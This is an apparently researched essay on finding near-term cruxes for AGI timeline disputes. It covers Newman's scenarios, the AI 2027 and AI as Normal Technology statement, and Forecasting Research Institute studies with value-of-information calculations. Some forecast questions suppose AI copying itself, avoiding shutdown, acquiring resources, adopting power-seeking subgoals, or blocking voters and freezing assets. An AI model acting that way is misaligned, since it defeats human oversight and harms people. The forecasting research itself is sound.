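| Training methods work for questions without clear answers | 85% | 15% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Newman's slow path includes increasingly impressive results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems. High scores are therefore only weak evidence for the fast path, although low scores would have counted heavily against it. In a footnote, Newman cites Jack Morris, who found it strange that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend in Boston. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's models, as Aaronson and Mowshowitz reported. The proof is stronger evidence for the fast path than a high score would be, because on the slow path AI struggles with problems that take people more than a few hours.

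Data-centre investment may slow for a time in the slow scenario, but this could happen in any year up to 2035. Continued growth through 2026 would therefore do very little to distinguish the two scenarios.

**Breakthroughs.** The 11% figure is based on a one-in-three chance of a breakthrough in any year on the slow path. A commenter counted seven breakthroughs in the previous ten years, including the transformer design behind modern language models. At that rate, there is about a 50% chance of at least one breakthrough in a given year and a 25% chance of at least one in each of two consecutive years. Seeing breakthroughs two years in a row would then provide 1.7 bits of evidence for the fast path rather than 2.9. Newman replied that he wouldn't defend his vague idea of a breakthrough or his guesses about how often they come. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty in 2021 when they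 tried to separate big innovations from routine adjustments.

Widespread use of agents looks like the best of the five tests, but Newman added that inertia, regulation and entrenched interests might delay adoption without slowing AI development. If that possibility lowers the probability of widespread use on the fast path from 85% to 60%, its absence would provide only 1.2 bits of evidence for the slow path.

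**Questions without clear answers.** AI's failure to improve at tasks that are by definition hard to measure is central to Newman's slow path, so the fast and slow scenarios should give that improvement very different probabilities. But Julius Simonelli, who read a draft, asked how anyone could know whether AI was improving at such tasks. Newman's evidence was people's general impressions, OpenAI's description of its own model and some benchmark results he only vaguely remembered. Two people could agree on the probabilities of 85% and 15% and still disagree about whether the improvement had happened.

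The indicators that could separate the paths are therefore hard to measure. Newman's slow path almost guarantees this, because on that path AI succeeds at exactly the tasks that are easiest to test. Several of the better indicators also overlap. If AI became much more reliable, agents, performance on long tasks and adoption by ordinary users would probably all improve together, so an observer shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

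### What the commenters would have accepted

Ryan Greenblatt asked Newman to suppose that by January 2027 AI did most of a research engineer's job and was as useful to an AI company's researchers as working ten times faster would be. Greenblatt gave this about a 20% chance. He inferred from the essay's emphasis on breakthroughs that it would hardly change Newman's view about AGI by 2030. Newman said it would change his view, because he thought a tenfold gain required something close to AGI. Greenblatt thought fast, cheap and fairly good AI engineers might be enough. Newman doubted this, partly because he had never led a team more than about five times as productive as he was alone. He wrote that if the gain came from AI that was still far from AGI, he would be very confused and couldn't predict how his view would change.

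Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, suspected that AI had been improving at whatever benchmarks measure and hardly at all at anything else. If so, AI would keep getting better at every neat test people devised and always seem about to transform the economy, but never do it. Ruthenis called the search for bets on the subject "a cursed problem". He said that AI agents displacing many experienced software engineers in 2025 or 2026 could disprove his view, but that it could be confirmed only gradually, as years passed without that displacement.

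Kokotajlo asked him for a feat that would move him significantly if AI managed it in 2025. Ruthenis suggested inventing a new field of science, even a minor one. Kokotajlo objected that there probably wouldn't be much time left to do anything by then. He proposed the test he had discussed with Erdil, in which AI replaces the engineers he would need to run his experiments. Ruthenis then came up with something more precise:

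- AI can solve harder and harder research problems, with almost no limit, as it spends longer on a single line of work.
- This helps much more than making many attempts in parallel.
- The amount of human supervision stays constant or grows very slowly.

Kokotajlo asked whether Ruthenis would change his mind if a model could solve mathematics problems with a billion steps of reasoning but not with a million. Ruthenis said no, because the model could generate proofs and check them until one worked. He would accept similar results on more open-ended tasks, or a record of the model's reasoning that showed it approaching the problem strategically. Kokotajlo thought something like this would probably happen before AGI. They had found an observation that would change Ruthenis's mind, which most of these exchanges failed to do. But neither gave a probability or a date for it, so nobody can say how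 much its absence should count as evidence.

Nathan Helm-Burger, who had taken Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet, expected AGI in two or three years because of particular ideas he wanted to test. If someone funded his experiments and the ideas looked like dead ends, he would change his estimate to 5 to 10 years. This is a good crux, but it depends on one person's unpublished ideas.

Readers also disagreed about how extreme the two paths were. One reader's own fast scenario reached superintelligence in 2026. Another thought the slow path was the median case and that the fast one would take more like 20 years than 4. Newman had deliberately chosen extremes, and an observation that separates them may do little to separate two forecasts that lie between them.

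In a later reply beneath *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman judged that events were closer to his fast path than his slow one, but not fully on it. He thought the awkward intermediate period had arrived. AI's best results, such as those in mathematics, seemed limited to certain kinds of problem or lacked deep insight. The early years of the slow path would look much the same, since in that scenario too AI is good at self-contained problems and bad at others. The two paths differ in how fast researchers inside the companies are moving, which Newman had doubted outsiders would be able to see.

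### Two opposed texts from April 2025

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, in which companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its introduction, which Manuel reproduced in an Effective Altruism Forum post also titled *AI 2027*, lists extrapolated trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI among its sources. The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. One of them, commenting on a sceptic's *My AI predictions for 2027*, put it at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, which means he saw about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast. He agreed with most of the sceptic's predictions as a median case.

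The other text is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to include important technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as people and organisations slowly learn to use it.

### The joint statement

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides had in common. The others revised it, and Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at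 least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides expected | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | A tool that spreads gradually and speeds up research, but not dramatically | How soon this period will end |
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much this reveals about AI's ability to do real jobs |
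| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | *AI 2027*'s authors expect a solution within about 10 years, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer |
| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029 | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
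| Importance | At least as great as the internet's | Whether something far more important will soon follow |

They also agreed on several policies, such as not giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems and having governments watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

The first subject in the table helps explain why the workshop failed. *AI 2027*'s authors accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI is close, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. They therefore disagree mainly about when strong AGI will arrive, and none of them expected it in the next three years. In a footnote, *AI 2027*'s authors added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, in which case some useful evidence could arrive a little earlier.

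The statement also hides some disagreement, because its authors agreed on words such as "possible" and "probably" rather than on percentages. *AI 2027*'s authors wrote that they only barely agreed that strong AGI would not come before 2029, and Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 gave it a 27% chance by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor could also call it unlikely while giving it 2%, less than a tenth of his figure. If they did, the absence of strong AGI by then would provide log₂(0.98 ÷ 0.73), or 0.4 bits, of evidence for their view, and its arrival would provide 3.8 bits for Kokotajlo's. The expected evidence would be 0.3 to 0.7 bits, depending on whose probabilities are used, which is at least as much as from the question that Kokotajlo and Erdil later debated.

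Both sides predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 already make that look doubtful, at least for mathematics. But the statement doesn't give the probabilities needed to tell which view the results favour.

The authors called for metrics that could distinguish the two futures in advance, and said they were working on some together. An Asterisk reader suggested asking whether AI could learn to handle complex travel bookings from 10 examples rather than 10,000. The same reader asked *AI 2027*'s authors what would happen if AI did 60% to 70% of AI research by 2027 but still needed people for the creative parts. Without an answer in advance, both sides could claim such a result as support.

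According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would be useful evidence, but its absence would only slightly weaken the case for short timelines. For example, if *AI 2027* gave it a 30% chance and Narayanan gave it 10%, its absence would favor Narayanan's view by less than 0.4 bits.

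### Capability and diffusion

A dispute about AGI can concern what AI will be able to do, its capability, or how fast people will put AI to use, its diffusion through the economy. In his slides for Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, with an example of each:

1. Researchers develop methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
2. Companies turn them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
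3. Early adopters use the products, for instance to make simple apps.
4. Individuals, organisations and laws adapt, which may eventually lead to highly personalised software.

Each stage can be slow for its own reasons. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although better technology exists and the consequences of not modernising have become obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) to show how hard it can be to change an institution.

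Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the guide after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, who then became more interested in their essay. They told these readers that they might have misunderstood it. Their forecast of slow change rests on slow diffusion, which they expect even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. A weak new model should therefore not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. In effect, they give such news a likelihood ratio of about 1.

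Slow diffusion can also be consistent with a short timeline. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform AI research first, inside a few companies that are eager to use it. Hospitals and law firms could be years behind without affecting that forecast. Diffusion could be delayed even after AGI. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues in *My AI Opinions* that AGI could shorten the delay by installing itself and training a customer's staff, but he considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a longer one.

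A forecaster can be right about AI's technical progress and wrong about its effects on society. In 2021 Kokotajlo described what he thought 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor found his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but thought his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded this. Someone who checked only the technical predictions would have become too confident in the rest.

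However, the two sides disagree about whether capability and diffusion are independent. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, written with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra discusses his argument that products such as driverless cars and travel-booking agents must learn from failures in the real world. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. On this view, slow diffusion also holds back capability, and companies can't build strong AGI just by improving models in the laboratory. If a company did, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about more than timing. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which means automating the research that makes better AI. So some news about capability should change their minds, and their advice to ignore breakthroughs is best read as applying to ordinary product releases.

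They have also made two testable predictions about capability. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that won debates or changed people's political opinions would not necessarily refute the second prediction, which covers only persuasion against people's own interests.

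Alexander replied that evolution had never pushed humans to be as good as possible at forecasting, so AI could surpass them. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that people can use AI too. After reading his reply several times, they still couldn't tell exactly where they and Alexander disagreed. They also thought he had misidentified the cruxes. He treated AI self-improvement as central, while they had barely mentioned it because they thought the main obstacles lay outside the technology. Disagreement about the cruxes makes it much harder to find an observation that would separate the two views.

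### Statements from both sides in 2026

Neither side thought events had refuted its view. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The group still shortened its timelines within months. These judgements are compatible because the scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts.

Narayanan defended his framework at a machine-learning conference in July. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but said he was not very worried about it, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception makes his position more reasonable but harder to test. Kokotajlo and his co-authors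 expect a sharp acceleration, so until one comes, both sides can say that events match their expectations.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since given more attention to measuring AI's ability to do AI research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. One source of evidence is an experiment described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. According to R&D World, agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing credits and web access. The researchers also ran the test with an OpenAI model. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that the agents wrote.

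The rejections fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they are only weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which didn't predict that AI would be doing all of a company's research by mid-2026 either. Good papers would have been more informative, because they would have surprised mainly one side. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If both sides wrote down beforehand when they expected reviewers to start accepting the papers, the repeated test could provide the kind of evidence that the 2025 workshop failed to find.

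## Organised searches for deciding questions by the Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has had forecasters spend months looking for disagreements about the near future, compared with two days at the 2025 workshop. Its researchers recruited people with opposed views of AI, got them to argue, and in two studies measured how much the answers to near-term questions would change their minds. The studies mainly concern whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, so they bear only indirectly on when AGI will arrive.

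### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

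Months of argument did little to bring AI experts and superforecasters together on AI. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Yet Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the groups often agreed about the next few years. Experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, a small gap compared with their disagreement about extinction.

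By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), both groups turn out to have underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Bits for the experts' view |
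|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 |

If these four results were independent, they would provide 6 bits of evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, or odds of about 64 to 1. They aren't independent, because better language models helped with all of them. If a single cause explained all four results, the total could be under 2 bits, still more than the 1 bit Yudkowsky won from Christiano when AI got its gold medal.

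The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Someone who was simply optimistic about technology would also have done well on AI and badly on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

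The Institute then checked whether forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions was correlated with their views about long-run risks. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This suggests that a long-run dispute can't easily be settled by finding out who makes better short-run forecasts. But the resolved questions covered weapons and carbon capture as well as AI, so the result doesn't rule out a link between accuracy on AI questions and concern about AI.

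One question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would provide 3.2 bits of evidence for the experts' view, but a no would provide only 0.12 bits for the superforecasters'. The expected evidence is therefore between 0.09 and 0.17 bits.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a smaller, more intensive study to test this. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

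The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put that chance at 10% or more. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls.

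Both groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that leaves humanity tiny or destitute for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Events outside the study explain part of that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4.

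Both groups could summarise each other's best arguments well, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubted that misunderstanding was the main problem. The sceptics tended to think many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants tended to think many things would have to go right for it to survive alongside something much more intelligent.

### How to score a crux

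Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent around ten minutes on each of 33 questions and around an hour on each of four others. They estimated how likely the event in each question was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used those estimates to calculate each participant's implied probability of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

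The researchers then calculated each question's value of information, which is how much one person expects to learn from the answer:

value of information = P(yes) × D(if yes, now) + P(no) × D(if no, now)

"Now" is the person's current probability of catastrophe, and "if yes" and "if no" are their probabilities after each answer. D(p, q) is the expected-evidence formula used earlier for Anna and Ben.

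In one of the researchers' examples, someone gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. She also gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. A yes would move her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and a no would move it to 15.7%. The value of information is

0.35 × 0.026 + 0.65 × 0.009 ≈ 0.015 bits.

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give her 0.72 bits of information, and this question provides about 2% of that. It would still have been among the best questions for the concerned group.

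To compare two people, the researchers used a second measure, the value of discrimination. They defined disagreement as D(a, b) + D(b, a), where a and b are the two people's probabilities of catastrophe. The value of discrimination is the disagreement before the answer minus the average disagreement after it. The two people may also disagree about how likely a yes is, so the average uses the geometric mean of their odds of a yes. A negative value means the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

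The researchers illustrate this with two invented people who disagree about AGI:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI | 99% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 60% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it does not | 60% | 0.4% |

Their disagreement about catastrophe is now 4.3 bits. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to 5.1 bits if it didn't. The compromise probability of AGI is 50%, so the average afterwards is about 2.5 bits and the value of discrimination is about 1.7 bits. The question removes 40% of their disagreement on average because they agree about how dangerous AGI would be and disagree only about whether it is coming. The real participants had no question nearly as good.

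### The best question for 2030

The strongest candidate was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated in real-world conditions. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of this conclusion, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

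Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for the pair whose result was the median, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

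Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, for a compromise of about 22%. On the researchers' measure, the answer should reduce this pair's disagreement by 5.35%. A cut of that size would reduce the 22.7-point gap to 21.5 points, the figure in the report. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7 points.

After two months of searching, the best question would close only about a twentieth of the gap, and mainly if METR found nothing. A positive finding would leave Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake, with the median sceptic's estimate rising tenfold to 1%. But the median sceptic also thought a positive finding had only a one in a hundred chance of happening.

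A low starting estimate limits how much any question can be expected to change it. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, because their possible future estimates, weighted by probability, have to average to the present one. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that 2030 is a long way from 2100.

Results vary a lot around the median pair. The METR question would remove 23% of the disagreement between a sceptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley. It would increase the disagreement within some other pairs, partly because some concerned participants would find a positive result reassuring, as a sign that testers had caught the problem in time.

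The next-best question for bringing the groups together was whether the computing power needed to match the best result on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold in a single month. Both groups tended to treat such a drop as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. Nearly everyone would also become more worried if AI, without being asked, wrote and deployed software that was better at writing AI.

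Each group, though, would learn most from a question about people it already trusted. The sceptics would update most if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would update most if prominent alignment researchers became less worried. The median sceptic wouldn't respond to the alignment researchers at all. Finding out whether those researchers had become less worried would therefore increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10% on average, since they will probably stay worried and this would affect only the concerned side.

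### Large disagreements that would not change anyone's mind

The two groups disagreed about the near future, sometimes by a lot. The table below shows the expected evidence for one group's near-term view over the other's, calculated from the median forecasts. The last column gives the effect on the median pair's disagreement about catastrophe, as measured by Rosenberg and colleagues.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected evidence (bits) | Expected change in disagreement about catastrophe |
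|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 1.7 to 2.0 | Almost none |
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models adopting subgoals useful for almost any aim, such as gaining resources | 65% | 14% | 0.8 to 1.0 | None |
| The METR finding | 25% | 1% | 0.4 to 0.9 | Down 5.4% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.1 | Down 0.1% |
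| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 10% | 20% | 0.05 to 0.06 | Up 1.6% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 0.01 | Up 1.0% |

The groups' near-term forecasts on the testing requirement differed almost as much as Anna's 90% and Ben's 10% did on their question, so either side could have made a good bet on it. But the median member of each group said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of catastrophe at all. To settle a long-run dispute, forecasters therefore need both an event they disagree about and a shared view of what it would mean for the larger question. Such shared views were much rarer in this study than disagreements about events.

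The mathematics question probably has its answer already. It asks whether AI will be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Aaronson and Mowshowitz have reported that Levent Alpöge made a computer-checked proof of it with Anthropic's models. A panel would still have to agree that prompts to an AI had identified the key pieces of the proof, but it probably would. Marcus stressed that Alpöge had guided the AI for months, but the question's rules allow human prompting. A yes would be 1 bit of evidence for the sceptics' near-term view, because they had thought that answer twice as likely as the concerned group did.

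A dramatic advance in AI should hardly affect the dispute about catastrophe, though it would slightly favour the people who worry about AI less. The median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if the advance happened and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's median was lower if the advance happened, at 20% rather than 23.75%.

### Conditional trees

The Institute also tried a different way of finding questions, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Conditional Trees* (2024). From May 2022 to October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interview started from the person's probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and the interviewers then asked which events would significantly change it. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either outright or given an earlier event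 in the same chain. These chains of events and updated probabilities form the branches of a tree.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change how likely they thought extinction was. For comparison, they did the same for the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms.

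Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison had a higher value of information than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The best score for a 2030 question about government by AI was 3.55% of the maximum. The event would happen if, for example, AI systems somewhere prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. To see what that score means, take someone who gives extinction a 1% chance. A question would score about 3.6% if it had a 5% chance of a yes and a yes would raise the estimate to 4.7%. By the formula above, with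 0.8% as the estimate after a no, the calculation is

0.05 × 0.053 + 0.95 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0029 bits,

out of a possible 0.081.

A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, scored 1.68%. The popular questions that look most relevant to timelines scored much lower, with 0.14% for one about AI reaching parity with human intelligence and 0.27% for one about a long-running bet on the Turing test. These superforecasters expected to learn very little about extinction from finding out when AI could match people, and more from seeing it do serious harm. The experts put more weight on AI's capabilities and on whether anyone had aligned it.

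McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is resource-intensive and suggest shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each. They also opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasting in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

### Catastrophe and arrival dates

The 2023 participants disagreed about the risk of catastrophe this century, which is a different question from when AGI will arrive. The median sceptic and the median concerned participant gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among concerned participants. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

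The sceptics expected such a long delay because the last 5% of tasks might include very important ones, and because AI's physical abilities might lag behind its cognitive ones. People might also choose not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. These arguments resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion. They imply that two people can share a forecast for highly capable AI and still disagree by four centuries about when its consequences will arrive.

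Timing also accounts for much of the disagreement about risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the population or making most people's lives miserable. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave these a 40% chance and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group put 35% before 2100 and 1% between 2200 and 3023, while the sceptics put 7.6% and 20% on the same periods. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called the sceptics' concern about the next millennium one of the surprising conclusions of this research.

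On the pace of change, participants disagreed most clearly about world economic growth. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070, and no member gave less than 15%. The sceptics' median was 2%, and none gave more than 11.2%. The answer would provide an expected 0.7 to 1.5 bits of evidence, but a negative answer could not be confirmed until 2070. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

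The most useful practice for timeline forecasters to borrow is asking, for every proposed event, how likely it is and how the larger forecast would change if it did or did not happen. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil answered only the second question in their 2023 exercise with six stages.

The discouraging 5% figure applies less well to timelines. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance would gain only about 0.01 bits from learning whether it will happen, because they are already almost certain that it won't. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance would gain 0.47 bits from learning the answer, about 40 times as much. Near-term questions could therefore change a timeline forecast more than they could change the sceptics' view of extinction.

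### How far to trust the answers

Both studies depend on people correctly predicting how they would change their minds, and there is evidence that they can't do this well. The concerned group mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, but during the same two months several of them lowered their estimates substantially because policymakers had started paying attention.

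Their answers could also depend on how long they thought. One question asked how likely a catastrophe would be if two AI disasters happened, the second much worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when they spent an hour on it. The lower estimate was below their starting point, presumably because some of them had thought more about how society would respond to the first disaster.

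The samples were small, with 11 people in each group in one study and eight forecasters in the other. Rosenberg and colleagues tested their rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the participants. A few of the top questions stayed near the top, but chance could explain much of the order below them. Participants were chosen because of their disagreement, so the size of the gap is no evidence of how common such disagreement is. Because nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts or researchers, neither study could separate the effects of forecasting skill and professional background.

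Opponents may also interpret the same question differently. Asked "Will an AI resist being shut down?", someone who thinks AI is dangerous might imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine something that counts only on a technicality. If so, they seem to disagree about what the answer would mean partly because they have different events in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues accept this and think better wording would only partly solve it. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* goes further, arguing that people who disagree often see the world so differently that a shared list of questions may not capture either side's reasoning.

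Rosenberg and colleagues do not claim to have found the best possible cruxes, and they invite readers to find better ones. But they doubt that any single question could resolve most of a large disagreement, because people who knew of one would probably disagree less already. That argument is weaker when the answer is still years away, since Alice and Bob can have an excellent question and still disagree until they see whether AGI arrives.

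In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a roughly monthly survey of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. The Institute can now observe how forecasts change instead of asking people to imagine it. If panel members also recorded in advance how they expected particular events to change their timelines, later surveys would show whether they were right.

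## Why forecasts part first over the automation of AI research

In the six-stage exercise of 2023, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts converged only once AI was doing basically all the research at its own company. The automation of AI research has played the same role in most of the disputes since. Newman most wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong.

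Until AI does much of the research, progress depends mainly on computing power, money and human researchers, and both sides can extrapolate the same trends in all three. AI systems that do research would be a new input that grows as AI improves, and forecasters disagree about how much it will add to progress. The disagreement could show up early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is done on computers, often has clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best.

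### The feedback loop

The argument for acceleration has three steps:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. Labour and computing power together produce better methods.
3. Better methods produce better AI, which supplies still more labour.

If this loop is strong enough, it could produce the software-only intelligence explosion that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about. Companies can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

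Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

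Sceptics doubt that large numbers of AI systems doing research would help much if people still had to do some of the work. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that a model can write far more code than a person without making anyone 100 times more productive, because its judgement is worse and it can't check its own work well enough.

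Much therefore depends on whether AI research is easy to check. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that it is, because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters a new video game. Cindy Wu, whose objection he was answering, thinks most of the work of building AGI is defining measures that a model can't game.

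**Computing power.** AI researchers find out what works by running experiments, which need chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion. In a second reasonable model, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest training runs, they are strong complements, so extra labour achieves little without extra chips.

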